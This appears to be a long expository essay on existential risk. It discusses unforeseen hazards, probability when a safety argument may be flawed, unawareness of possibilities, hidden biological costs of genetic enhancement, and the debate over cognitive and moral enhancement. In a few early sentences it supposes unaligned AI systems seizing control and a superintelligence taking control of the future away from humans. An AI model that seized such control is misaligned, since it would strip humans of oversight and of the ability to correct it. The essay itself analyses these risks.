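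Another objection is that the list already covers nearly everything, because categories such as "unaligned AI" and "engineered pandemics" are so broad that most future surprises may fall inside them. Dickens tried to draw up a complete set of categories and gave up after about a dozen. One was "extinction via global loss of motivation to reproduce", which covers a great deal but doesn't specify what might cause the loss or how likely it is. A complete list of single hazards would also miss their combinations. Torres imagines a loss of biodiversity that would kill one billion people and a regional nuclear war that would kill two billion. If they happened together, they might push the global ecosystem past a threshold and kill six billion. A list of eleven hazards contains 55 possible pairs, which Torres says researchers have hardly studied.

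The objection about broad categories is largely right for enhancement and superintelligence. Both are already on the list, so most surprises will concern how they cause harm or how serious it is. Ord's 1 in 30 is therefore not an estimate of how likely AI is to fail in an unexpected way. Much of that risk is presumably included in his 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, but no published estimate separates it out. Aird notes that Ord never states exactly which failures the 1 in 10 covers. It might cover only systems that seize control, or also obedient systems that make catastrophic mistakes and systems that serve a malicious owner.

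Ord did not go higher because he expected future safeguards to be better. If societies come to take existential risk seriously over the next 50 to 100 years, they may have strong protections in place before the most dangerous technologies arrive. Dickens finds this reasonable but warns against complacency, since the protections may exist only if people work on them now. The only objection Dickens finds compelling is that superintelligence matters more than any unknown hazard, because it could take control of the future away from humans. A friendly superintelligence might also remove most of the other risks, including undiscovered ones. This objection makes unknown hazards less important in general, but it also makes a great deal depend on one technology, whose own failures may be unforeseen.

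### When the argument for safety is wrong

Experts sometimes calculate that a known hazard is extremely unlikely to cause a disaster. The calculation may itself contain an error nobody has noticed, as it did at Castle Bravo. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed how to allow for this. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument for safety is sound. Then

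P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound, which is the figure the experts report. P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed. Suppose the reported risk is one in a billion, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk of disaster is 1 in 1,000 if it is. The sum is

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

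The overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. If the experts refined their calculation and reported one in a trillion, the overall risk would hardly change.

A second argument for safety would help much more, provided it did not share the first one's weaknesses. If each argument had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both would be flawed in only one in a million cases. If the risk of disaster when both are flawed were still 1 in 1,000, the risk of disaster from flawed arguments would drop to one in a billion.

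Particle accelerators show why independence is hard to secure. Bostrom reports speculation that high-energy experiments might create a small black hole or start the collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. Current theory suggests that neither can happen. A separate argument, which does not depend on that theory, is that cosmic rays naturally collide at far higher energies than accelerators reach, and the Earth has survived. But Bostrom points out that something other than energy might matter, and that an experiment might combine the relevant conditions for the first time. Torres raises the same worry about the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists might carry out an experiment in three years and discover two years later that it is dangerous.

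The formula is an ordinary rule of probability, so any dispute must be about the numbers put into it. Researchers can get some idea of P(not A) from how often published calculations in a field turn out to be wrong. P(X|not A) is much harder to estimate. A flaw in the case for safety doesn't make the disaster likely, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. If P(X|not A) were also one in a billion, the overall risk would be one in a billion too, however often experts made mistakes. The thousandfold increase in the example depends on the guess of 1 in 1,000.

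Even so, the formula sets a minimum, so a very small reported risk is only as believable as the argument behind it. A company may calculate a tiny risk for a genetic treatment or an AI system, but for anyone deciding whether to rely on that calculation, the risk cannot be lower than P(X|not A) multiplied by P(not A).

### Whether the unknown can have a probability

Any estimate of P(X|not A) has to include disasters that come about in ways nobody has described. Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to assign probabilities to such possibilities. They use "unawareness" to mean not having thought of a possibility, as distinct from having thought of it and being unsure whether it is true.

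The debate is mostly among Bayesians, who represent a person's beliefs as degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. On the orthodox view, these degrees of confidence obey the rules of probability, and a person who learns evidence E adopts the confidence they previously had on the supposition that E was true. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with someone who has been given a wrapped book and has not opened it. They think it might be a novel or a collection of poems, and they have never heard of short stories.

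The probabilities of all the possibilities must add up to 1, and learning about a new genre does not change what is possible. So an orthodox Bayesian has to give the person a third option, "something else", called the catch-all. Suppose the person assigns 0.6 to a novel, 0.3 to poems and 0.1 to something else. When they find out about short stories, they can split the 0.1, perhaps into 0.06 for short stories and 0.04 for whatever remains, and leave the other two numbers unchanged. A researcher who discovers a new existential risk could split the probability of Bostrom's "something unforeseen" in the same way.

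Critics reply that nothing justifies the 0.1. We normally judge how probable a hypothesis is by how well it fits the evidence, and we cannot do that without knowing its content. The philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote of the "utter intractability" of the catch-all. A physicist in the 1890s could compare two classical theories by their fit with the data, but could not do the same for a theory nobody had formulated. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn therefore propose giving the catch-all an indefinite probability or none at all. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson include only the possibilities a person is aware of, and add others as the person becomes aware of them.

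Without a catch-all, the person with the book would start with probabilities of 2/3 for a novel and 1/3 for poems. Both probabilities would have to fall to make room for short stories. Some philosophers, including Richard Bradley and Joe Roussos, defend Reverse Bayesianism, a rule by which the two should keep their ratio of two to one. Steele and Stefánsson reject the rule. An existential-risk researcher without a catch-all could still say that AI is three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics, but could give the overall chance that humanity will survive only by assuming that the list of risks is complete.

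de Canson defends the orthodox view by denying that we know nothing about a hypothesis just because we cannot state its content. If the friend who gave the book loves experimental literature, it may well be something other than a novel or poems. A physicist who knows how many successful theories scientists have later abandoned has good reason to expect that the current ones will go the same way, and so to put a high probability on a theory that nobody has thought of. de Canson adds that ordinary hypotheses can be just as hard to assess. Someone with no training in physics, told that the candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum gravity, understands those two no better than "something else". If we had to discard every hypothesis whose relation to the evidence is unclear, we would lose many that nobody wants to discard.

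This is a convincing answer to the claim that a catch-all can never have a probability, but its usefulness for existential risk depends on the historical evidence. The scientists of 1930 would have missed most of the risks on Ord's list, which is good evidence that today's list is also incomplete. It is much weaker evidence that one of the missing hazards will cause a catastrophe. Physicists can count many abandoned theories, but no unforeseen hazard has yet destroyed humanity. That record offers little reassurance, because nobody would have survived to observe such a case.

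Even with a good probability for the catch-all, we could not compare two policies by their expected value, because we would not know how good or bad the outcomes it covers would be. Roussos discussed unawareness as a problem for longtermists in a 2021 talk. Suppose a research programme reduces the chance of a known AI catastrophe by one percentage point. It will also affect the chances of outcomes nobody has considered. If reasonable estimates of this further effect range from as good as another two-point reduction to as bad as a two-point increase, the programme is worthwhile on some estimates and harmful on others. Some critics of longtermism conclude that concern for the whole future gives us no reason to prefer the programme to doing nothing.

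The obvious reply is that unknown effects cancel out, because we have no reason to expect more harm than benefit from them. Critics answer that we have reasons to expect more harm and reasons to expect more benefit, and cannot weigh them against each other. For example, research on controlling AI might inspire other safety work, or it might make companies complacent. The considerations people have thought of are also not a random sample, since what occurs to people depends on their interests and whom they talk to.

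How much this matters depends on how widely reasonable estimates range. The critics' case for a very wide range is strongest when every effect counts equally, however remote. It is much weaker for someone who wants to stop a genetic treatment from killing the people who take it, because that goal depends on effects that are fairly immediate and mostly of familiar kinds.

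## Hidden costs of altering human biology

A genetic change can work as intended and still harm the person who carries it, because it also alters things its makers were not examining. Improving a body is harder than repairing one. A surgeon repairing a damaged heart valve knows what a healthy valve does, but someone trying to improve a healthy brain's memory has no better brain to copy. Even repair often goes wrong. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) cites a claim that medicine did more harm than good until about 1900.

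### Why evolution has not done it already

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, proposed a question to ask about any enhancement before trying it. If the change would be an improvement, why have we not already evolved to be that way? They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. Natural selection has had at least 200,000 years to try out small changes to the human body, and a simple change that helped people survive and have children would probably have spread. If it hasn't, the change may have a cost that nobody has noticed. Bostrom and Sandberg accept three kinds of answer that would make such a cost less likely:

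- **Changed trade-offs.** The change was a bad bargain for hunter-gatherers but is a good one now, because living conditions are different.
- **Value discordance.** The change reduces the number of descendants people leave, but gives them something they value more.
- **Evolutionary restrictions.** The change would have helped, but natural selection could not produce it or has not had time to.

Suppose a company develops a pill that improves long-term memory. If it works by making the brain use more energy, changed trade-offs explain why humans did not already evolve better memory. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy, which was a heavy burden when food was scarce. Today most people in rich countries could easily eat a little more. But if the pill works by reducing the need for sleep, this explanation does not apply, because sleep has other functions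 that scientists understand poorly.

Evolutionary restrictions would not explain why humans had not already evolved the benefit of a pill that merely raised the level of a substance the body already makes, because natural selection could easily have raised it too. They might explain why humans had not evolved the benefit of a memory chip implanted in the brain, since no organism can grow high-performance silicon chips. Even then, the chip's designers would have to explain why selection had not improved memory in some other way, such as by adding brain tissue.

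The remaining answer is value discordance, meaning that people may want a good memory for reasons that have nothing to do with leaving descendants. But if this is the only answer, the pill must reduce fitness somehow, and its makers should be able to say how. If they can't, the unknown effect might be a serious illness that appears years later. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the "Doogie" mice, which scientists genetically engineered to have better memories. The mice were also more sensitive to pain. A person who knew about that side effect might well decline the better memory.

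A good answer to the challenge removes only one reason for expecting trouble. A memory pill might still damage the liver, for instance, for reasons unrelated to how human memory evolved. Failure to find an answer isn't decisive either, since animal experiments or long experience with a drug may show that it is safe. Bostrom and colleagues want people to use the challenge alongside clinical trials.

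The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan objected that the challenge assumes natural selection produces optimal bodies, which it does not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that they are looking for places where selection falls short, and that overrating evolution will only raise more false alarms. That is true if people judge the answers strictly. The greater danger is that they will accept weak ones, because a story about why a profitable drug would have been useless on the savannah is easy to make up and hard to test.

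### One gene, several effects

Most hidden harms of genetic changes come from pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits. The ε4 version of the APOE gene raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, but it also makes childhood diarrhoea less common and may protect the developing brain. A clinic that removed ε4 from embryos in a place where diarrhoea kills many infants might cause deaths within a few years and prevent dementia only decades later.

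Natural selection does little to remove a gene that harms people late in life, because by then they have usually had their children. A gene's prevalence is therefore poor evidence that it is harmless in old age. Experiments to detect such harm are slow. A laboratory mouse lives for two or three years, and a trial that edited human embryos would need about seventy years to show how the edit affected dementia.

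Sickle-cell disease shows how removing a harm can also remove a protection. People with one copy of the sickle-cell variant resist malaria better than those with none, while people with two copies develop a potentially fatal anaemia. When both parents have one copy, each child has a 25% chance of inheriting two. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that genetic screening could guarantee every child exactly one copy, which natural selection cannot do. But if everyone had one copy and screening then stopped, a quarter of the next generation would have the disease.

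### What ten edits might do

Common diseases such as diabetes and schizophrenia are polygenic, meaning that many genetic variants each change the risk slightly. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) modelled the effects of editing several of these variants in an embryo or in the cells that produce eggs and sperm. For each disease, they took variants that large genetic studies had linked to it and ranked them by the expected benefit of editing them. Assuming that each variant helps cause the disease, they then calculated the lifetime risk for an average genome after up to ten edits.

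| Disease | Lifetime risk without edits | Predicted risk after ten edits |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | under 0.6% |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.1–0.2% |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% |

The reductions for diabetes and heart disease are so large because some protective variants are rare. Nearly everyone has two copies of the riskier version, and in the model, editing replaces both. Five edits would lower LDL cholesterol, the kind that clogs arteries, by about five standard deviations, which would put the average edited person far outside the normal range.

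Visscher and colleagues describe all this as speculative and think editing on this scale might become technically possible in about thirty years. Researchers still know very few of the variants that cause common diseases, as opposed to variants that tend to be inherited with the causal ones. If the two most important variants for heart disease turned out not to cause it, for example, the predicted reduction in risk would fall from about 32-fold to 9.5-fold. Editing tools can also cut DNA in the wrong place. And a variant's effect depends on diet, medicine and other conditions, which will have changed by the time an edited child is middle-aged.

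Pleiotropy is harder to allow for. Visscher and colleagues call it "the norm in genetics" and say that little is known about the different effects a variant may have at different stages of development. They suggest limiting edits to combinations of protective variants that occur naturally. But by their estimate, the chance of having ten protective variants against Alzheimer's is one in two billion. About four people alive today would have that combination, too few to show whether it is safe.

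*Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), a comment in the same issue of *Nature*, objects that the technology carries considerable risk and that its benefits are uncertain. The campaigning publication Biopolitical Times, in *Briefly Noted*, called the article by Visscher and colleagues eugenics and pointed out that scores of countries and an international treaty prohibit creating genetically modified children. Visscher and colleagues concede much of the scientific objection. Where their assumptions fail, the benefits will be smaller than predicted or the edits will do harm, so the real risks after editing would probably be higher than those in the table.

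### Selection and editing in 2026

Embryo selection is already on sale. Parents who use IVF can have several embryos tested and choose one, without changing any genes. Testing for an extra chromosome or a single-gene disease is well established. Newer companies also add up the effects of many genetic variants to predict common diseases and other traits. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* reported in December 2026 that Nucleus Genomics says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict height, eye colour and intelligence.

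These predictions are much weaker than tests for single-gene diseases. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the company's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, choosing the highest over an average embryo would gain about half as much, and only if the model is right. Visscher and colleagues cite calculations that a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to shift a trait by one standard deviation, which is 15 points for IQ. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) reports that professional organisations have called the companies' promises premature and reckless, and that scientists are divided. *Embryo testing* (Ilic, 2026) observes that the technology now yields more information about embryos than is clinically useful.

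Editing embryos could create a wholly new biological hazard, whereas selection is unlikely to, because it can only choose among combinations that two parents could have produced anyway. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them immune to HIV. He went to prison, and many scientists called for a moratorium. Commercial interest has since returned. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company that is using cells to test its method of repairing disease-causing genes. The company hopes to show that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks. Repairing one faulty gene is far more modest than making the ten edits in the model.

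### Caution or prohibition

The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama thinks governments should permit therapy and restrict enhancement. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argued that human rights rest on a shared human nature, which biotechnology could change. In a 2004 essay for *Foreign Policy*, he added that our good qualities are bound up with our bad ones, so people who never felt jealousy would never feel love either. He argued that anyone who altered one trait would alter others, and could not foresee the result.

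Fukuyama's argument implies pleiotropy in human character, meaning that a gene affecting one trait also affects others. The Doogie mice show that such links can exist, but other traits may not have them, and the accompanying change need not be bad. Bostrom and colleagues consider a drug that makes people more compassionate. Compassion may have been a disadvantage in the past because it led people to spare enemies who later came back to fight. Many people today would consider that willingness to spare enemies a benefit. Researchers would have to investigate the links trait by trait, which is a better argument for careful testing than for a general ban.

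Buchanan argues that Fukuyama and like-minded critics wrongly treat natural selection as a careful engineer whose work we should not disturb. Selection has no foresight and can't deliberately undo its mistakes. The appendix may be an example. It easily becomes infected, but a smaller one becomes infected more often, so selection may have had no gradual way to remove it. Leaving the genome alone also has unintended effects, since new mutations appear in every generation. Buchanan concludes that the danger of unintended harm calls for precautions, such as preferring reversible changes that stay within the present human range.

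Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that many objections to enhancement come from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. In one experiment they cite, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar, then offered to swap. About 90% kept what they had, although roughly half should have preferred the other gift. Bostrom and Ord admit that the students may have grown attached to their gifts. Californian electricity customers provide better evidence. Among those with reliable but expensive service, 60.2% preferred to keep it and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service. Among those with the less reliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it and 5.8% preferred the more reliable one.

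The reversal test is meant to expose status quo bias. Suppose someone thinks that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall. We then ask whether lowering it would be good. If they say no, they believe that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. That would be a remarkable coincidence, and unless they can explain it, we have reason to suspect bias.

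One explanation that would satisfy the test is that evolution has already found the best value, which is plausible for the size of the heart relative to the body. Bostrom and Ord deny that this holds for intelligence, because modern life makes new demands on it and food is no longer scarce. Another explanation is that the change itself would be too disruptive, as when a country switches to metric units. To answer that, they imagine a poison in the water supply that lowers everyone's intelligence, and a safe gene therapy that permanently raises it by just enough to make up for the loss. Surely people should take the therapy. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would want to add more poison to prevent this, yet the result is the same as if people had enhanced themselves in the first place.

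The argument works well against the view that today's average intelligence is ideal. It is less useful for assessing hidden biological costs, because Bostrom and Ord assume that the enhancement is medically safe. They also note that the test is less decisive for very large changes, since it would be unsurprising for the best value to lie somewhere within a wide range. The test therefore supports modest improvements more strongly than the radical ones that would produce posthumans.

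Bostrom and Ord argue that the unexpected consequences of enhancement may be good as well as bad. An early hominid tribe debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans could not have foreseen literature or music. More intelligent people might also anticipate dangers that we have not thought of, although they might use their abilities badly. But waiting another generation for evidence would mean losing the benefits only for that long, whereas going ahead and causing irreversible harm would mean losing them permanently. That is a reason to go slowly with any change that would be hard to undo, even for people who don't think human nature is ideal.

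### When a medical harm becomes existential

Even a terrible side effect is not an existential catastrophe if it affects only some people. For an enhancement to end humanity through biological harm, nearly everyone would have to adopt it (U), they would all have to share the same serious defect (S), nobody could discover the defect until it was too late to stop (L), and there would have to be no way back (N). The probability of all four is

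P = P(U) × P(S|U) × P(L|U and S) × P(N|U, S and L)

Each factor is the probability of one condition given that the earlier ones hold. If each were 1 in 10, an illustrative figure, the product would be 1 in 10,000. But people are much more likely to adopt an enhancement if its defect is hidden, so estimating the four probabilities separately and multiplying them would give too low an answer.

Near-universal adoption of embryo edits is unlikely because they require IVF. If 1% of people had their LDL cholesterol lowered by five standard deviations, the population average would fall by only 0.05 standard deviations. The edits would also spread slowly by inheritance. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a recessive mutation with a 10% fitness advantage needs 92 generations, or about 2,300 years, to go from 0.01% of the population to half of it. Competition between countries could speed up adoption.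 Visscher and colleagues report that 64% of respondents in one Indian survey favoured editing for intelligence, far more than in any other country surveyed, and they expect that some governments might permit it for fear of falling behind. Still, if 99% of eight billion people adopted an edit that proved disastrous, 80 million would not have it, so the species could survive even if civilisation collapsed.

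A shared defect is easier to imagine. Farmers have planted so many similar high-yielding crop varieties that one disease can ruin a whole harvest. Visscher and colleagues think the same worry about humans is mostly unfounded, because tens of thousands of places in the genome contribute to the traits they studied and people would edit only a few. Much genetic diversity would remain, but diversity elsewhere in the genome may not help if the edit itself makes people vulnerable. Using different edits for the same purpose across clinics would help more.

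The timing of defects makes extinction much less likely, since those that prevent reproduction tend to show up early and later ones usually leave it intact. In the fastest possible case, every baby born from next year onwards would have the same edit. If it made them infertile, doctors would find out in about 25 years, when the first of them tried to have children. Everyone older would still be unedited, and many of them could still have children. If the edit instead killed people at seventy, nearly everyone would have it by the time anyone noticed, but they would also have had children and grandchildren.

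A genetic edit might be harmless until a new virus appears that people with the edit can't resist. Two edits that are safe separately might be dangerous together, and so harm only children who inherit one from each parent. To be an existential risk, either problem would also have to affect almost everyone.

The final condition, that there is no way back, is also doubtful. A society able to edit every embryo could probably edit them again, and it could keep frozen eggs, sperm and embryos from before the change. If the change came from a pill, people could stop taking it. Recovery would be harder if people had come to depend on a technology and then lost it, as in the sickle-cell example. It would be a disaster for a quarter of children to be ill, but three quarters would not have the disease.

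Extinction through a hidden medical defect is therefore very improbable, as long as adoption is gradual and some people remain unedited. A change in what people want is a more plausible danger. It needn't interfere with reproduction, so the timing of its effects offers no protection, and no blood test would reveal it. As Agar fears, people might be able to reverse the change but see no reason to. Unedited people could then help only if the majority still listened when they said that something was missing.

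## Greater ability without better motives

A safe drug that improves memory would help a terrorist studying viruses as much as it would help a doctor. No clinical trial would detect this danger, because the drug works as intended and the harm comes from how people use it.

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that cognitive enhancement, which raises mental abilities such as memory and reasoning, is dangerous for this reason unless moral enhancement goes with it. Moral enhancement means improving people's motives or conduct, and they had in mind biological methods such as drugs and genetic changes. The bioethicist John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes their five claims before attacking them. In brief, they are:

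1. Causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress lets small groups, and even single people, harm millions, and cognitive enhancement would speed it up.
3. A population as large as ours is bound to include a few people who want to do such harm, unless moral enhancement is extensive.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale is not possible now and probably won't be soon.
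5. So scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the danger until effective moral enhancement exists.

These claims rest on a view of how morality evolved. Persson and Savulescu (2011) explain in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that humans spent nearly all their history in societies small enough for everyone to know each other, with tools that affected only their immediate surroundings. Altruism and a sense of justice evolved under those conditions and still apply mainly to one's own group, but they now have to restrain people whose weapons can kill on other continents.

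Persson and Savulescu also cite evidence that complicates this picture. If the wars of the twentieth century had killed the same share of people as wars in a typical tribal society, two billion would have died instead of 100 million. Institutions and education have evidently restrained people a good deal without changing their biology. They reply that a single outbreak of violence can now do far more damage.

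### Whether harm is easier than benefit

Persson and Savulescu illustrated the first claim with the gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007, most of them within minutes. Hardly anyone ever gets the chance to save 32 lives that quickly. Harris calls the claim "manifestly absurd". In December 2009 Jasper Schuringa, a passenger on a plane carrying 290 people, overpowered a man trying to set off a bomb. Giving children polio vaccine on sugar lumps is also quick, and smallpox vaccination has saved a number of people comparable to the number the disease once killed.

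Persson and Savulescu answer that such rescues are possible only when a threat already exists. Any driver could plough into a crowd today, but few will ever be able to save as many people. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes one card and stands only if nearly all stay in place. Killing a person takes away all the good in their future, whereas saving them once secures only one of the many conditions for it.

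For existential risk, the relevant comparison is the narrower one between attack and defence. Harris is right that a vaccine can save as many people as a virus would kill. But the World Health Organization needed ten years and every country's participation to eradicate smallpox, while a group could start an epidemic much faster by releasing the virus at major airports. Bostrom similarly expects a destructive self-replicating nanobot to be considerably easier to develop than an effective defence against it. The first claim is therefore plausible for some weapons, which is enough to support the argument.

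### A small fraction of a large number

Suppose that a fraction f of people would use a weapon capable of destroying civilisation if they had one. If N people of average character have the weapon, the chance that at least one of them would use it is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

The table takes f to be one in a million, and then supposes that moral enhancement halves it.

| People with the weapon | Chance that someone would use it | Chance after moral enhancement |
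|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.0005% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1 million | 63% | 39% |
| 10 million | over 99.99% | 99.3% |

The fraction is only illustrative, but Persson and Savulescu do expect perhaps millions of people to acquire the power to destroy life on Earth this century. By then, halving the number of malevolent people would hardly help. With ten million holders, moral enhancement would have to reduce the fraction a thousandfold, to one in a billion, to bring the chance down to 1%. Limiting the weapon to 10,000 people would have the same effect. Harris similarly objects that Persson and Savulescu think a very few malevolent people are enough to endanger everyone, yet claim only that moral enhancement could *reduce* malevolence.

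The calculation leaves out much that would lower the risk. Laboratories can vet their staff, and many attacks fail. The premise that such weapons will spread to millions is also uncertain. According to *The Bioethicist Who Cried “Synthetic Biology”* (2017), bioethicists have feared almost since their field began that someone will use biotechnology for mass destruction, and they raise this fear again when new techniques emerge. No attack on that scale has happened so far, which is some reason to doubt the predictions, though few people had the necessary skills during that time.

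### Whether cleverer people would be safer

Bostrom favoured raising human intelligence even though it would also help "evil persons", because cleverer people could deal with many other threats. He also recommended influencing the order in which technologies arrive, so that vaccines and other defences come before the weapons they counter.

A general rise in intelligence would not produce that order by itself. In an essay for Slate, Torres quotes Bostrom's estimate that a 1% improvement in the mental performance of ten million scientists would speed up science about as much as 100,000 extra scientists. Some would work on vaccines, but others would make discoveries that help people build weapons. Torres warns that faster progress could also shorten the time before large numbers of people can destroy the world.

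Harris's best argument for cognitive enhancement concerns accidents. The astronomer Martin Rees warned that a global village will have its global village idiots, and that just one could be too many. Better judgement might stop a careless person from releasing a virus, whereas kindness would not. Torres (2016) agrees in *Agential Risks* that far more people could cause a catastrophe by mistake than would do so on purpose. Professionals already have accidents with dangerous microbes, and hundreds of millions of hobbyists handling them at home would presumably have more.

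People with higher IQs tend to be healthier and less likely to die early, and one explanation is that they make fewer dangerous mistakes. But this evidence compares people who face much the same hazards, whereas a more intelligent society would also create new ones. Torres points out that humans, the most intelligent animals, caused climate change and built nuclear weapons. The evidence on IQ is a reason to expect fewer accidents with existing technology, but not necessarily fewer accidents overall.

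Harris also argues against delaying cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement is ready, because nobody knows when that will be, and people would go on dying of diseases that enhanced scientists might have cured. Persson and Savulescu deny that they ever proposed such a delay. They had called progress worse only "in one respect", and they need science to discover the means of moral enhancement. Fenton had already made the same point against them in *The perils of failing to enhance*, arguing that holding back cognitive enhancement could hold back moral enhancement too. Gordon and Ragonese later reached the same conclusion in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* by extending Harris's objection about delay. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about whether biological moral enhancement deserves a share of the research, and less about whether research should continue.

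Persson and Savulescu have nevertheless gone further than their original claim. They speculate that technological development became worse *all things considered* around when it first gave people the means to end worthwhile life on Earth, and will remain so until people can handle those means responsibly.

### Reason, motives and dangerous people

Harris thinks that greater intelligence would improve people's motives. He argues that racism, for instance, usually rests on false beliefs, and that education has already reduced it. Persson and Savulescu reply that people often know what is right and fail to do it. They suspect that much tolerance is superficial and can give way to violence, as it did in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) questions whether cognitive and moral enhancement can be separated as neatly as Persson and Savulescu assume. If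 moral judgement depends partly on reasoning, a drug that improves reasoning may also improve moral judgement.

The effect of greater ability would depend on the person. Torres imagines a world in which every citizen has a button that would destroy humanity. To press it deliberately, someone would have to want their own death as well as everyone else's. Most states and political terrorists want to survive, so they would not press it, but they might still cause a catastrophe by misjudging how many nuclear weapons they could safely use.

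Torres finds no notable group that has wanted both to die and to kill everyone else. In 1997, 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves without attacking anyone else. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but it expected its own followers to survive the world war it prophesied. Individuals with private grievances are more worrying. Torres thinks that the two teenagers who carried out the Columbine school massacre would have pressed a doomsday button.

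Greater intelligence might restrain some religious extremists by helping them understand outsiders and find errors in their own reasoning. It would probably not have restrained Ted Kaczynski, a Harvard-educated mathematician who sent bombs because he wanted to bring down technological civilisation. Ignorance usually isn't what makes radical environmentalists dangerous either. Those who want humanity gone are often right about the damage it has done to other species, and greater intelligence would only make them more capable of carrying out their aim. Torres infers this from a handful of cases, but they are enough to show that intelligence alone is not a reliable safeguard.

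Torres (2017), in *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks*, argues that moral enhancement, too, could reduce the threat from some malicious people and increase it from others. For example, someone who already regards humanity as a plague on the planet might become more determined to harm people if a drug deepened their compassion for animals.

### How moral enhancement could fail

A mistake in moral enhancement could be harder to correct than the problem it was supposed to solve. Fabiano (2018), in *Probing the risks of moral enhancement*, describes a man who hates violence and takes a pill to make himself less aggressive. He then finds violence even worse, so he takes another pill, and then another. Eventually he believes that no amount of happiness could make up for the violence in the world, and he favours human extinction, which would have horrified him before he took the first pill.

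In a second version, Steve takes only one pill. It makes him less aggressive but also less outraged by poverty, and he stops doing much about it. He could reverse the change, but he no longer wants to, because he now finds moral outrage too close to violence. A whole population that made the same mistake could make it permanent without anyone forcing them to.

Fabiano argues that Steve's approval of the pill proves little, because the pill has changed the judgement Steve uses to assess it. Normally, if someone had lived with less aggression and thought that even less would be better, that would count as evidence. The argument applies only to treatments that alter what people value. The danger is greatest when the change is permanent, since a drug that wore off every evening would give Steve a regular chance to reconsider.

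Useful traits may also come with harmful ones. The hormone oxytocin appears to make people more generous and cooperative, and proponents of moral enhancement have cited it as early evidence that such enhancement is possible. But it also makes people favour their own group. Fabiano cites models of human evolution in which cooperation with non-relatives could develop only together with hostility to outsiders. If the two are so closely linked, a drug that made individuals more cooperative could make groups more likely to fight each other, which Persson and Savulescu hoped to prevent. Suppressing group loyalty might not help, because people with little of it tend to care mainly about their own gain.

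Harris similarly worries about losing anger, because he thinks a person who felt no strong aversion to someone who had tortured their family would have lost part of their morality. Persson and Savulescu agree that some anger is necessary, and they rely on a sense of justice to keep it in proportion. They also concede that more altruism and justice would weaken family ties to some extent. They find this acceptable where those ties lead to nepotism, though many parents might disagree.

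That disagreement is one instance of a wider problem: people have no common standard of moral improvement. In *Better Living Through Chemistry*, Sparrow objects that calling a drug's effect "moral enhancement" assumes a contested account of what acting morally is. He argues that, on Persson and Savulescu's account, alcohol and ecstasy could also make people more moral.

Fabiano still considers moral enhancement extremely desirable. He wants its designers to follow a form of virtue theory, which means balancing many traits rather than maximising one. This would probably have prevented Steve's first mistake, but it would have helped less with the second, since nobody knew that his outrage and aggression were connected.

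### Freedom and compulsion

Harris's other objection is about freedom. He quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that there would be no virtue in doing right if people could not do wrong. He would rather keep this freedom than give it up to survive.

Persson and Savulescu answer with a dilemma. If people can be free even though earlier causes fully determine what they do, then a treatment that causes them to do right more often takes away no freedom. If freedom instead requires that nothing fully determines their choices, then no treatment could fully control them. Either way, they say, an enhanced person would resemble someone who is already good and finds cruelty unthinkable. This is a fair answer where a treatment strengthens a person's own reasons for acting well.

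The concern about greater ability without better motives does less to justify the "God Machine" that Persson and Savulescu (2016) defend in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*. This imaginary computer predicts people's decisions and prevents them from deciding to commit atrocities. Persson and Savulescu argue that it would leave people extensive freedom, and that protecting the victims justifies the loss of the rest. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* observes that an intervention that restricts only what people can do might leave their immoral motives intact. On some definitions, it would not be moral enhancement. Whoever ran the machine would also decide what counted as an atrocity.

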